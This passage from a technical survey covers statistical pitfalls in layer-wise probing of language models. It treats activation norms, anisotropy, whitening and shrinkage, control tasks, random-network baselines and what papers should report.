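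The models with the smallest ratios hardly changed, which fits the explanation that first tokens with large norms distort the average. But Gemma changed most with a ratio of only 11, so the size of the first token's norm can't fully explain the changes. Two easy checks are to leave out the first token and to normalise each token before averaging. Normalising after averaging doesn't remove the distortion, because the large vector has already dominated the average.

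### Raw or normalised activations?

The argument for probing normalised activations is that the next block receives them as its input. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, the block's computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length. A probe on raw activations could therefore rely on differences in norm that the next block can't use.

But later updates turn a token's vector less when its norm is large, and only the raw activations show this. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees, while the same update turns a vector of length 10 by less than 6 degrees. Raw activations are also the natural choice for a researcher who plans to steer the model, since steering acts on the raw stream.

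Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, compared structural probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on layer-normalised ones in the base version of GPT-2. A structural probe maps each word's vector to a point so that the distances between points reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. They trained one probe of each kind at each of 26 places in the network, two per layer plus two at the input.

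Raw activations scored highest at point 16 (0.7755) and normalised ones at point 15 (0.7741). On average, normalised activations scored 0.005 lower, and the two versions differed by more than 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the raw norms grow sharply. If the two best probes disagreed on 10% of the development set's 33,686 links, the 0.0014 difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.0017, even if the links were independent. These scores are therefore not enough to tell which version is better at its peak, or whether the peak really moved by half a layer.

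The larger differences at the end of the network are harder to attribute to the choice of test sentences, but their cause is unclear. Vigneaux and colleagues argue that the comparison isolates the division by each token's standard deviation, because the probe can absorb the rest of layer normalisation. This holds for the best possible probe, but their probes all started from the same learning rate and trained for at most 40 passes through the data, so the larger raw norms could also have changed how well they trained. Repeating the raw sweep with one global rescaling per layer would separate the two explanations.

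Even normalised activations can change in scale with depth if the researcher saves them after the learned gain is applied. Srivastava and Kanan found that the average gain before the feedforward part of LLaMA-2 7B rises almost steadily from layer to layer. The penalty on a probe trained on those vectors would again be weaker at later layers.

Normalised activations are better for claims about what the next block can use, and raw activations are better for claims about what the stream contains. In either case, the researcher should first equalise the scale of the layers, so that any remaining difference between the raw and normalised curves reflects differences between tokens. If the curves then disagree only in the last few layers, the objection about growing norms doesn't apply to a peak in the middle layers, but it still applies to the size of that peak's lead over the final layer.

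## How does anisotropy distort comparisons between layers?

Layers with the same overall scale can spread their activations differently over directions. Activations are anisotropic if they spread more in some directions than in others. The word "anisotropy" covers three patterns, which affect different scores and need different remedies.

### Three patterns with one name

In an anisotropic layer, every activation contains the same large vector, so all of them point roughly the same way. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* shows that if every vector has length 1, this average equals the squared length of the mean vector, and the total variance is 1 minus the average. An average cosine of 0.99 therefore means that only 1% of the squared length comes from differences between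 tokens.

One or two of the 4,096 coordinates in a vector are far larger than the rest. A researcher can find them by comparing the largest coordinate with the median.

When a layer has a **fast-decaying covariance spectrum**, most of the variance left after subtracting the mean lies in a few directions. The participation ratio measures this concentration, as does the number of principal components needed to keep, say, 98% of the variance.

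Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the first and third patterns in 21 language models, using the same sentences in ten languages. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 1,024 |
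| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but the variance in OPT is spread over thousands of directions and the variance in Qwen3 over at most two, the lowest number the procedure allows. A high average cosine therefore doesn't imply a low effective dimension.

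The average cosine also changes with depth. In four of the five model families, it rises quickly over the first layers, stays high, and drops sharply in the last two layers. Holmström and colleagues report values above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, although they also report a dip to 0.57 in the middle of XGLM-4.5B.

The spectrum does not always change along with total variance or alignment with a shared direction. In the small standard networks that *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* trained for comparison, the participation ratio rose markedly in the later layers, while the total variance of the normalised vectors showed no strong trend. In the redesigned networks, the vectors became more aligned with a shared direction with depth, but the participation ratio stayed fairly stable.

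Even the full set of variances doesn't show which directions a label follows. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point about IsoScore\*, a measure of anisotropy that depends on the same ratio as the participation ratio. Two layers can have identical scores even if the label follows the highest-variance direction at one layer and the lowest-variance direction at the other.

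### Cosine similarity needs a baseline at each layer

Suppose a researcher asks whether sentences with the same meaning have similar activations. Let b be the average cosine between unrelated sentences at a layer, and r the cosine between two matching sentences after subtracting the layer's mean. If all vectors have about the same length, the raw cosine between the matching sentences is about

b + (1 − b) × r.

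If r is 0.3 at every layer, the raw cosine is 0.44 where b is 0.20 and 0.965 where b is 0.95. A plot of raw cosines would show similarity rising steeply in the middle of the network, even though the sentences are equally related throughout.

Ethayarajh (2019) compared word representations in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, subtracting a separate baseline for each layer. This removes the false rise, but in the example it leaves a similarity of 0.24 at the first layer and 0.015 at the second, because a large shared vector also shrinks the differences between pairs. Dividing these values by 1 − b, where b is the layer's baseline, gives 0.3 at both layers. Subtracting the layer's mean vector before computing any cosines has the same effect and is simpler.

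Averaging over tokens raises the baseline b, because it leaves the shared vector unchanged while the individual parts partly cancel. If b is 0.5 for single tokens whose activations are otherwise independent, it is about 0.95 for averages of 20 tokens. Holmström and colleagues saw a similar difference in a score for how much languages mix among each point's five nearest neighbours. Subtracting the mean changed a model's peak score by at most 0.010 for single tokens, but by up to 0.127 for sentence averages.

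Comparisons between layers also need a baseline for the spread of chance values. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for layers in Llama whose update points against the previous layer's, using a cosine below −0.1 as the cut-off. Pairing updates from different tokens gave cosines with a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cut-off is about three standard deviations from chance. If the updates had spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would have been 0.016 and the cut-off more than six standard deviations away. These figures pool 16 layers, and a layer with more concentrated updates would need a stricter cut-off.

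### A few very large coordinates

Suppose one coordinate equals 100 in every vector, and the other 4,095 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine of about 10,000/(10,000 + 4,095), or 0.71, because of that one coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called such coordinates "rogue dimensions".

The most extreme coordinates are called massive activations. Sun and colleagues found coordinates a thousand to a million times the typical size, mainly on the first token and on delimiters, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

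A coordinate that is 100 in every vector has no variance, so subtracting the mean removes it completely. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* argues similarly that massive activations contribute a lot to the norm but little to the variance, because they stay roughly constant across inputs. It cites Sun and colleagues for this constancy and does not measure it, but *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) offers some direct support. In Qwen3-4B, the vector of the token with the massive activation kept nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers, and its norm was stable through the middle layers.

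This defence works when every row contains the same constant, such as when each row is a text's final token, but it fails when a researcher pools all tokens. Suppose one token in 30 is a first token with 100 times the norm of the others, always in the same direction. The variance along that direction is then about (1/30) × (29/30) × 100², or 322 times the squared norm of an ordinary token. Even after centring, that direction holds more than 99% of the variance. If the pool used by Holmström and colleagues included first tokens, this could explain why two components were enough for Qwen3.

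The same imbalance affects measures of how compressed a layer is. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the token vectors of one text into a matrix and ask what share of the total squared length lies along its strongest direction. Let M be the squared norm of the first token, R the sum of the squared norms of all the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. They prove that

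strongest direction's share ≥ (M + αR)/(M + R).

If 100 ordinary tokens have norm 1 and the first token has norm 100, the share is at least 99%, even if the ordinary tokens all point in different directions. Entropy, their other measure of compression, is low whenever one direction dominates.

In LLaMA3 8B, removing the first layer's feedforward update to the first token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, when it would otherwise fall to 0.02. The low entropy in the middle of this network therefore depends heavily on one token and is weak evidence that the ordinary tokens have become simpler.

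This weakens one explanation for middle-layer peaks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 MTEB tasks of Skean and colleagues on larger models and found the best scores between 25% and 75% of depth, 10% to 20% above early and late layers. Because the low-entropy layers score well, they argue that compression helps on these tasks. But their ablation measured only entropy, attention and norms, so it doesn't show that compression causes the higher scores. A first check would be to recompute entropy without the first token and see whether it still drops in the layers that score best.

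### Equally readable, differently scored

Unequal variance can distort a comparison even when the mean is zero. Suppose layer E has two coordinates. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second. Layer F is the same except that the first coordinate is multiplied by ten. Layer G is layer F rotated by 45 degrees.

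The label is equally readable at all three layers, since a linear probe can undo the stretching and the rotation with its weights. With unlimited data, the best linear probe has an accuracy of 0.87 at each layer. A mean-difference probe, the class-average probe from earlier sections, can't undo these changes because it uses only an activation's position along the line between the class averages. At layer F, that line runs mostly along the stretched coordinate, where the signal is weak compared with the noise.

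The table shows how anisotropy affects several scores and what each remedy does. The penalised probe uses least squares with an L2 penalty of 10. Whitening linearly transforms the activations so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations.

| Score | Layer E | Layer F | Layer G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Penalised probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
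| Mean-difference probe | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| … after standardising | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| … after removing the top component | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| … after whitening | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA with the label | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| … after standardising | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| … after whitening | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The penalised probe loses accuracy at layer F because most of the signal lies in the coordinate with little variance. To use that coordinate fully, the probe must give it a large weight relative to the other coordinate, which the penalty discourages. Linear CKA falls because the stretched coordinate dominates the similarities between examples.

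Centring wouldn't change any number in the table, because a probe's constant term absorbs a shared mean and CKA already includes centring. Holmström and colleagues report CKA scores in a narrow range, 0.58 to 0.73 across 21 models. The shared direction can't be the cause, as they claim, because their formula centres every column. Dominant high-variance directions are a more likely reason, as is their small sample of about a thousand sentences, which raises the baseline of ordinary CKA scores.

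Standardising corrects the uneven spread in layer F but not in layer G. After the rotation, both coordinates vary by similar amounts, and the uneven spread appears as a correlation between them, which standardising doesn't remove. Standardising therefore works well when a few coordinates are oversized, but poorly when the spectrum decays quickly and its main directions don't line up with the coordinates.

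Removing the top principal component creates a new false difference between layers. At layer E, the direction with the most variance separates the classes, so removing it also removes the class information. Removal doesn't guarantee that the remaining variance is evenly spread, either. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* gives an example with four directions, in which the top two hold 99.1% of the variance. After those two are removed, one of the remaining directions still has about a thousand times the variance of the other.

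### Keeping most of the variance can discard the label

Keeping the same number of components at every layer retains a different share of the variance at each one. Fixing the share instead doesn't solve the problem, as Holmström and colleagues found when they tested a published measure of how far languages share a representation. The measure keeps enough components for 98% of the variance, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's tokens, and counts how many tokens match another language's distribution better than their own language's.

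For Qwen3-8B this share peaked at 0.90 in the middle layers, where the method had kept only two components. If those components contained no information about language, a token would fit one of the other nine of the ten equally common languages best about 90% of the time, so the peak need not reflect extensive sharing between languages. A probe restricted to the two components identified the language at about chance level, while a probe on everything the method had discarded was 96% to 99% accurate.

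The measure failed in the opposite direction for XGLM-4.5B. Capturing 98% of its variance took 1,702 components, which kept the information about language, and the share was 0.03. Yet after training on English examples, XGLM-4.5B did nearly as well on tasks in other languages as BLOOM-7.1B, whose share was 0.79.

A few top components may also miss what the network is about to output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* found that the predicted token's direction makes an average angle of 84 to 87 degrees with the main directions of variance, so a researcher who keeps only those few directions discards most of the prediction signal. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions makes an average angle of about 89 degrees with any given axis, so the near-orthogonality needs no special explanation, such as the paper's suggestion that models keep the two apart to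 protect the prediction.

### Whitening with too few examples

In the table, whitening gave equal scores at equally readable layers, but those scores were computed assuming unlimited data. With few examples, whitening makes all layers look the same even when they differ.

For example, three points in a plane form a triangle. Whitening stretches and rotates the plane until the points vary equally in every direction, which makes any triangle equilateral and erases all information about its original shape. With four points, the transformation can freely rearrange only three, so some differences in shape survive.

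In general, let X be the matrix of centred activations, with one row for each of n examples and d columns. Centring makes the rows add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. Suppose n is no larger than d + 1 and the rows span all n − 1 of them, as they normally do. Then:

1. Write X = USVᵀ (the singular value decomposition), where U has n − 1 perpendicular columns of length 1, S holds the sizes of the directions, and V holds the directions themselves.
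2. Whitening replaces S with a constant, which leaves √(n − 1) × UVᵀ.
3. The linear kernel matrix, also called the Gram matrix, is then (n − 1) × UUᵀ.
4. The columns of U fill the whole space of vectors whose entries add up to zero, so UUᵀ is always the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry.

The result contains no information about the layer, because every pair of examples is equally far apart and the Gram matrix would be the same for random numbers. Ordinary linear CKA with any yes/no label is 1/√(n − 1) at every depth, or 0.071 for 200 examples, and CKA between any two layers is exactly 1. Debiased CKA doesn't help, because the unbiased HSIC is exactly zero and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

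At a width of 4,096, this happens with up to 4,097 examples, which is also the most that a linear probe can fit whatever their labels. Even with 8,000 examples, two unrelated whitened layers would have an ordinary CKA of about 4,096/7,999, or 0.51.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proved more generally that any similarity score unchanged by invertible linear transformations of the activations can't distinguish two layers that each span as many directions as there are examples. Whitening before computing CKA creates such a score. Centring raises the largest number of examples for which this problem occurs from d to d + 1.

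Whitening can also harm a probe. A mean-difference probe on activations whitened with the training data is equivalent to a least-squares probe without a penalty. As shown earlier, that probe's accuracy can fall close to chance when there are about as many training examples as directions.

### Shrinkage as a compromise

Shrinkage whitens the activations only partly. Instead of the measured covariance matrix C, the researcher whitens with

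(1 − a) × C + a × v × I,

where v is the average variance per direction, I is the identity matrix, and a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0 this is full whitening, and at a = 1 it only changes the overall scale. A direction with variance s ends up with variance s/((1 − a)s + av).

With a = 0.1, a direction with 100 times the average variance ends up with a variance of 1.11, one with average variance ends up at 1, and one with a hundredth of the average ends up at 0.09. The strong directions no longer dominate, and the weak ones, which are hard to estimate from a small sample, stay small. The Gram matrices of different layers can therefore differ again.

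The right amount of shrinkage depends on the layer. At layer F, the mean-difference probe has an accuracy of 0.86 with a = 0.01, 0.77 with a = 0.1 and 0.70 with a = 1, while at layer E its accuracy is 0.87 with all three values. Using a = 0.1 at every layer would leave a false gap of ten points between E and F.

For a mean-difference probe, choosing a is equivalent to choosing the penalty of a least-squares probe, so a researcher can tune it at each layer in the same way. CKA has no prediction error to tune against, but a researcher can plot the debiased CKA curve for several values of a, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If the peak moves to a different depth as a changes, its position depends on how much weight the score gives to high-variance directions, and the curve alone can't show which layer makes the label easiest to read.

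## What should a layer-wise curve be compared with?

Even after a researcher has dealt with selection, sample size and scale, a score above chance can reflect something simple, such as which words the input contains. A film review that includes "awful" is probably negative, and a probe can use that word at any layer where the word can still be decoded. How easily words can be decoded changes with depth, so a sentiment curve can rise and fall even if the network never combines the words into an overall sentiment for the review.

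Chance level is the same at every layer, so subtracting it does not change the shape of the curve. Researchers use several other baselines, each of which rules out a different explanation for that shape.

| Reference | What it means if the layer scores higher |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the labels |
| A random label for each word | The probe does more than memorise words |
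| The embedding layer | Later layers make the property easier to read than the word vectors do |
| A classifier on surface features | The layer offers more than those features of the text |
| A random twin | Training made the property easier to read |

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels shows how high a probe can score by chance, but not where a real signal comes from. *To See or To Please* (2026) probed three vision-language models to separate activations recorded with an image from those recorded without it, and the best layers scored at least 0.99. As a control, it gave random labels to 1,000 activations that were all recorded with an image, and no layer scored above 0.53.

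The control tested whether a probe could separate two random halves of one kind of input. It was meant to answer the objection that any two kinds of input might be trivially separable inside a transformer. But the two halves don't differ systematically, so a probe would fail on them even if the objection were right. A proper test would give the same inputs, with and without images, to a copy of the transformer with random weights.

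*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used shuffled labels to check whether a probe was computing the answer itself. The probe learned which tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to attend to, and predicted the model's final answer with 88.0% accuracy. With random labels it reached 28.2%, and the paper concluded that the probe was reading out information rather than performing extra computation. However, when every example has its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new examples, even if it is powerful enough to solve the questions. A linear probe scored only 31.9% on the real labels, so the attention probe may well have done some of the computation.

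### A random label for each word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control task that a powerful probe can learn. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "pizza" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can still do well on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training set.

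Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On layer 1 of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about grammar in the network.

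The next table compares layers using the linear probe. The untrained network in the first row takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input, but its own weights are random.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is slightly more accurate than layer 2 but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 is more accurate because it is closer to the word vectors, which makes word identity easier to read.

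Selectivity is not a corrected accuracy, though. Between layers 1 and 2, accuracy on real tags falls by 0.6 points and accuracy on random tags by 6.0, so the whole gain in selectivity comes from layer 2 being worse for memorising words. Selectivity also depends on the probe. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised the selectivity of layer 1 to 33.0, a bigger change than the difference between the layers. The paper describes layer 2 as more selective with every probe and on both tasks, but for grammatical links between words, the simplest probe was slightly more selective at layer 1 (6.7) than at layer 2 (6.2).

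Control accuracy also depends on the network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave each word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The probes learned 69.6% of the tags from GPT-2 and 45.7% from the copy. A control task therefore measures both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can identify words from the network's activations.

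A control task is poorly suited to some properties, such as a word's lemma (its dictionary form). In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for lemma and for inflection, such as past tense. Selectivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the lemma, even though lemma accuracy in early layers was 0.8 to 1.0. They concluded that lexical retrieval relies entirely on memorisation. But a word nearly always has the same lemma, so the lemma task, like the control task, gives each word a fixed label. We would therefore expect near-zero selectivity at any layer where a probe can identify the word.

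*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the random tags for making the task relatively trivial and unlike natural language. It instead proposes a control function, which replaces each activation with something simpler, such as a vector for the word without its context. The gain is the amount of information about the real label that is lost in the replacement. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that selectivity and gain have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy loss. In its experiments, however, the rank correlation between selectivity measured by accuracy and gain measured by cross-entropy was only 0.09 to 0.16.

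### Word vectors and surface features

A network's embedding layer provides word vectors without context, so it is a convenient baseline for claims about what later layers add, provided the baseline uses all of the input's tokens. If a probe reads only the final token of each review, and that token is always a full stop, every review looks the same at the embedding layer, apart from any information about position. The probe can then do little better than guess, and later layers will beat its score as soon as attention copies information about a word like "awful" to the final position. Averaging the embeddings over the whole review gives a fairer baseline.

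A surface classifier predicts the label from features such as word counts, length and punctuation, without using the network's activations. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses one in a test of moral language, where probes on the activations must beat a word-frequency classifier by at least ten percentage points. A fixed margin is easy to apply, but how convincing it is depends on the number of test items.

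### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for correlations with sentiment in a randomly initialised BERT. It averages the activations over the tokens of each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, computes the principal components at every layer, and marks each component whose correlation with sentiment has a p-value below 0.05. With 12 layers and 50 components per layer, for example, we would expect about 30 of the 600 components to be marked by chance. The paper deliberately omits any correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper, these weak correlations would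 probably not survive one.

A probe on the same randomly initialized network also scored above chance in cross-validation. Random weights scramble the word vectors but don't erase them, so the average over a sentence still depends on its words. The probe may therefore have found a real relation between activations and sentiment, which is why a multiple-comparison correction is the wrong remedy. It would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned this relation. Only a comparison with other randomly initialized networks of the same architecture can show that error.

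The paper's test works like the permutation test but uses random twins instead of shuffled labels. The p-value is lower when fewer twins score at least as high as the trained network.

With 100 twins, the results were quite different from a comparison with guessing:

- **Sentiment (1,000 sentences).** Every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer's score was significantly higher than the twins'. The gap did widen towards the later layers, so training may still have made a difference that the test was too weak to confirm.
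- **Parts of speech (500 sentences).** Only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the twins.
- **Locations of places.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160M. The twins kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The trained model was clearly ahead by the final layers, by about 25 times the spread among the twins.

The probe's R², the share of variation it explains, was already about 0.45 at the embedding layer, and in the twins it fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. If it had stayed at 0.45 in every layer of the trained network, subtracting the twins' curve would still have produced a steady rise from 0 to 0.07. Scoring higher than the twins therefore doesn't show that the later layers contain a better map than the embeddings. To show that, the researcher also has to compare the later layers with the embedding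 layer.

### Twins have curves of their own

A random twin's curve can also have a peak. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probed Pythia-70M for signs of memorised text. In the twin, the score peaked at 0.327 after the first layer and fell to −0.042 at the sixth. In the trained model, it peaked at 0.643 at the fourth layer and was still 0.241 at the sixth. The twin's average over layers was about three fifths of the trained model's, so comparing the trained model's scores with zero would have greatly overstated the contribution of training.

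The twin's score depends on the task. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features in three language models gave scores of 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones, where 0.50 is chance. The paper attributes the twins' above-chance scores to similarities between word embeddings that persist through the random layers. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance everywhere. The models in that paper had to follow a chain of links for several steps, and no single token reveals the result. Chance is close to the right reference for a property like that, but a researcher has to run the twin to find this out.

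The choice of which weights to randomize also matters. Resetting all of them, as Li and colleagues did, tests the effect of all the training, including what the embeddings learned, while keeping the trained embeddings tests what training adds in the later layers. On parts of speech, a probe with a hidden layer reached 47.9% on their fully random GPT-2, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. The untrained network in the ELMo experiment, which kept trained word vectors, reached 96.3%. The tasks and architectures differ, but trained word vectors probably account for much of that gap.

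### When the surface signal changes with depth

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a single-author preprint, is the most detailed study of baselines for layer-wise curves. It aims to detect whether a benchmark's questions were in a language model's training data. A probe is trained to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that should not have been in that data. If the two sets differ in wording, the probe can succeed even if the model has memorized neither.

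Braun simulated activations that contained no memory of the questions, so every detection was a false positive. The obvious method, subtracting a surface classifier's accuracy from the best layer's, gave false positives in 3% of simulations with 96 surface features and in 99% with 1,200. With more features to fit on the same examples, the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, which made the layers look better by comparison. The penalty and training size therefore need to be chosen as carefully for a surface baseline as for a probe.

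Braun next tested the shape of the curve instead of its height, using

T = Σ w(l) × accuracy(l),

where the weights w(l) add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every layer doesn't change T, so the surface classifier drops out. But weights that increase with depth will detect any rising curve, whatever the reason for the rise. When the surface difference became 50% stronger over the depth of the simulated network, T gave a false positive 72% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In a second simulation, where noise built up in the residual stream, the surface signal faded with depth. T was then negative before any memorisation was added, and the test could no longer detect it.

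To correct for this, Braun measured the surface curve by dividing the reference questions into two groups that differed in some surface feature. Braun chose the groups to be about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the real sets. The model had seen neither group, so the probe's scores show how well a surface difference alone separates them at each layer. Subtracting this baseline at each layer reduced the 72% to 5%.

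The baseline must come from samples as large as those in the real comparison. When Braun used half as many questions for the baseline, false positives rose from 6.7% to 21.7%. Those rates match 4 and 13 out of 60 simulations, so neither is precise, and the second simulation showed no such difference. There is still reason to expect the problem, because learning curves are steeper at some layers than at others.

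Braun also compared two ways of judging significance. Resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probes gave false positives in up to 9% of simulations, whereas shuffling the labels and refitting the probes gave them in about 2%. With 40 to 60 simulations per setting, 9% isn't clearly above the intended 5%. But resampling only the test items leaves out the variation from training the probes, so the bootstrap interval applies only to those particular probes and is too narrow for a claim about the layers.

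In real networks, the surface curves varied across layers. Braun tested two Pythia models on WikiMIA, a dataset that compares older Wikipedia text with newer text. A classifier with no access to the models distinguished the older text from the newer with about 86% accuracy. The baseline curves, which compare only unseen texts with each other, peaked in the middle of the network and ranged over 12.6 points in one model and 29.1 in the other. A difference in style between two sets of texts can therefore produce a middle-layer peak by itself.

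On better-matched texts from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, each curve varied by only 2.7 to 3.9 points across layers. Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between this variation and how easily a surface classifier separates the texts. That correlation is based on six tests and comes almost entirely from the difference between WikiMIA and the Pile. Among the four Pile tests, the curves varied less when the texts were easier to separate.

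### Subtraction removes bias and adds variance

A baseline is an estimate with its own noise, and subtracting it passes that noise on to the result:

Var(score − baseline) = Var(score) + Var(baseline) − 2 × Cov(score, baseline).

Braun's last experiment shows how much this can matter. It used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose makers had put some PIQA benchmark questions into its training data, either 7 or 50 times, and held others back. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, which looked like a detection.

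That p-value treated the baseline as exactly known. When Braun re-estimated the baseline from eight different random splits, the estimates had a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above zero. With a ratio of 1.31, the full standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as large, so the result is only 1.47 standard deviations above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

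Other details suggest a false positive. The low p-value was for the questions inserted 7 times, not for those inserted 50 times, and the result wasn't significant before the subtraction. The makers had chosen at random which questions to insert, so there was no systematic surface difference to remove. Subtracting a baseline could only make this test worse, and an ordinary permutation test on the uncorrected curve would have been valid.

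Subtracting a baseline reduces the typical error only if the bias it removes is larger than the baseline's standard error. Suppose a difference between two layers has a standard error of 2 points, the baseline estimate has a standard error of 3 points, and the two errors are independent. If the surface signal biases the difference by 6 points, subtraction reduces the typical error from √(2² + 6²) = 6.3 points to √(2² + 3²) = 3.6. If the bias is only 1 point, subtraction increases the typical error from 2.2 points to 3.6.

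The simplest way to reduce the noise in a random-twin baseline is to average several twins. In the EEG study, Jeon and colleagues found that two draws of the same random twin differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. If the scores are roughly normal, an average difference of 0.030 means a standard deviation of about 0.027 per draw. A baseline from one twin is then uncertain by about ±0.05, and the average of ten twins by less than ±0.02. Scoring the network and its twins on the same test items also helps, because some of the noise cancels.

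### Is a random twin too strict?

Random networks can carry useful features, so a trained layer may hold much information about a property and still fail to beat its random twin. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own part-of-speech results. The layers that didn't beat their twins still hold part-of-speech information, but much of it was already in the embeddings and survived the random layers.

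Probes can also get similar scores for different reasons. Probes on ELMo's layer 2 scored only 0.3 points higher than probes on the untrained network at predicting real tags, but 10.5 points lower at memorising random ones. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on layer 2 rely less on word identity and more on what ELMo learned from context. They also describe an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which trained and untrained networks scored almost the same when the probes had plenty of training data, but the trained networks scored clearly higher when the probes had less. Comparing learning curves can therefore reveal a benefit of training that a single score misses.

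A researcher can also measure what a layer adds to the baseline. One way is to train a probe on the surface features and the layer's activations together, then compare it with a probe trained on the surface features alone. Another is to test on items whose labels the surface features don't determine. For example, "run" can be a noun or a verb, so a probe that tags such words more accurately than always guessing each word's most common tag must be using context.

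A twin can also be too lenient a comparison. In the GPT-2 experiment by Li and colleagues, word identity was harder to decode from the random network than from the trained one. Some of the trained network's advantage in predicting parts of speech may therefore come from clearer word identity rather than grammar. Trained and random networks can also differ in activation norms and effective dimension, which affect probes as described earlier.

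To narrow the question, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing the network with a copy in which only one block of layers has been reset, or with a partly trained copy. Resetting layers 10 to 12, for instance, tests whether how readable a property is at layer 12 depends on what those three layers learned. The paper also suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations, but an ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation, so this is not a useful baseline for such a probe.

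## What should a paper report about a layer sweep?

The evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims about the layer-wise curve. The table lists the minimum evidence that would support each common claim.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The best layer scores 0.80 | A layer chosen on other items, and an interval from resampling whole groups of related items |
| Layer 21 is the best | Paired comparisons with every other layer, corrected for their number, that rule out all the others |
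| The property is readable by layer 14 | A test of all layers that controls the family-wise error rate |
| Middle layers beat the last | A middle layer fixed in advance or chosen on other items, and a paired interval for its lead |
| Model A's curve is higher than model B's | The same items and number of candidate layers for both, and an interval for the difference |
| Model A peaks earlier than model B | For each model, a 97.5% confidence set of possible best layers, with no overlap in depth |

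Every row applies only if the researcher equalised the scale and tuned the penalty at each layer. To claim that the network learned the property, the researcher also needs a random twin. The last two rows compare two particular models, so a claim about larger models in general needs several models of each size.

### Dividing 2,000 items

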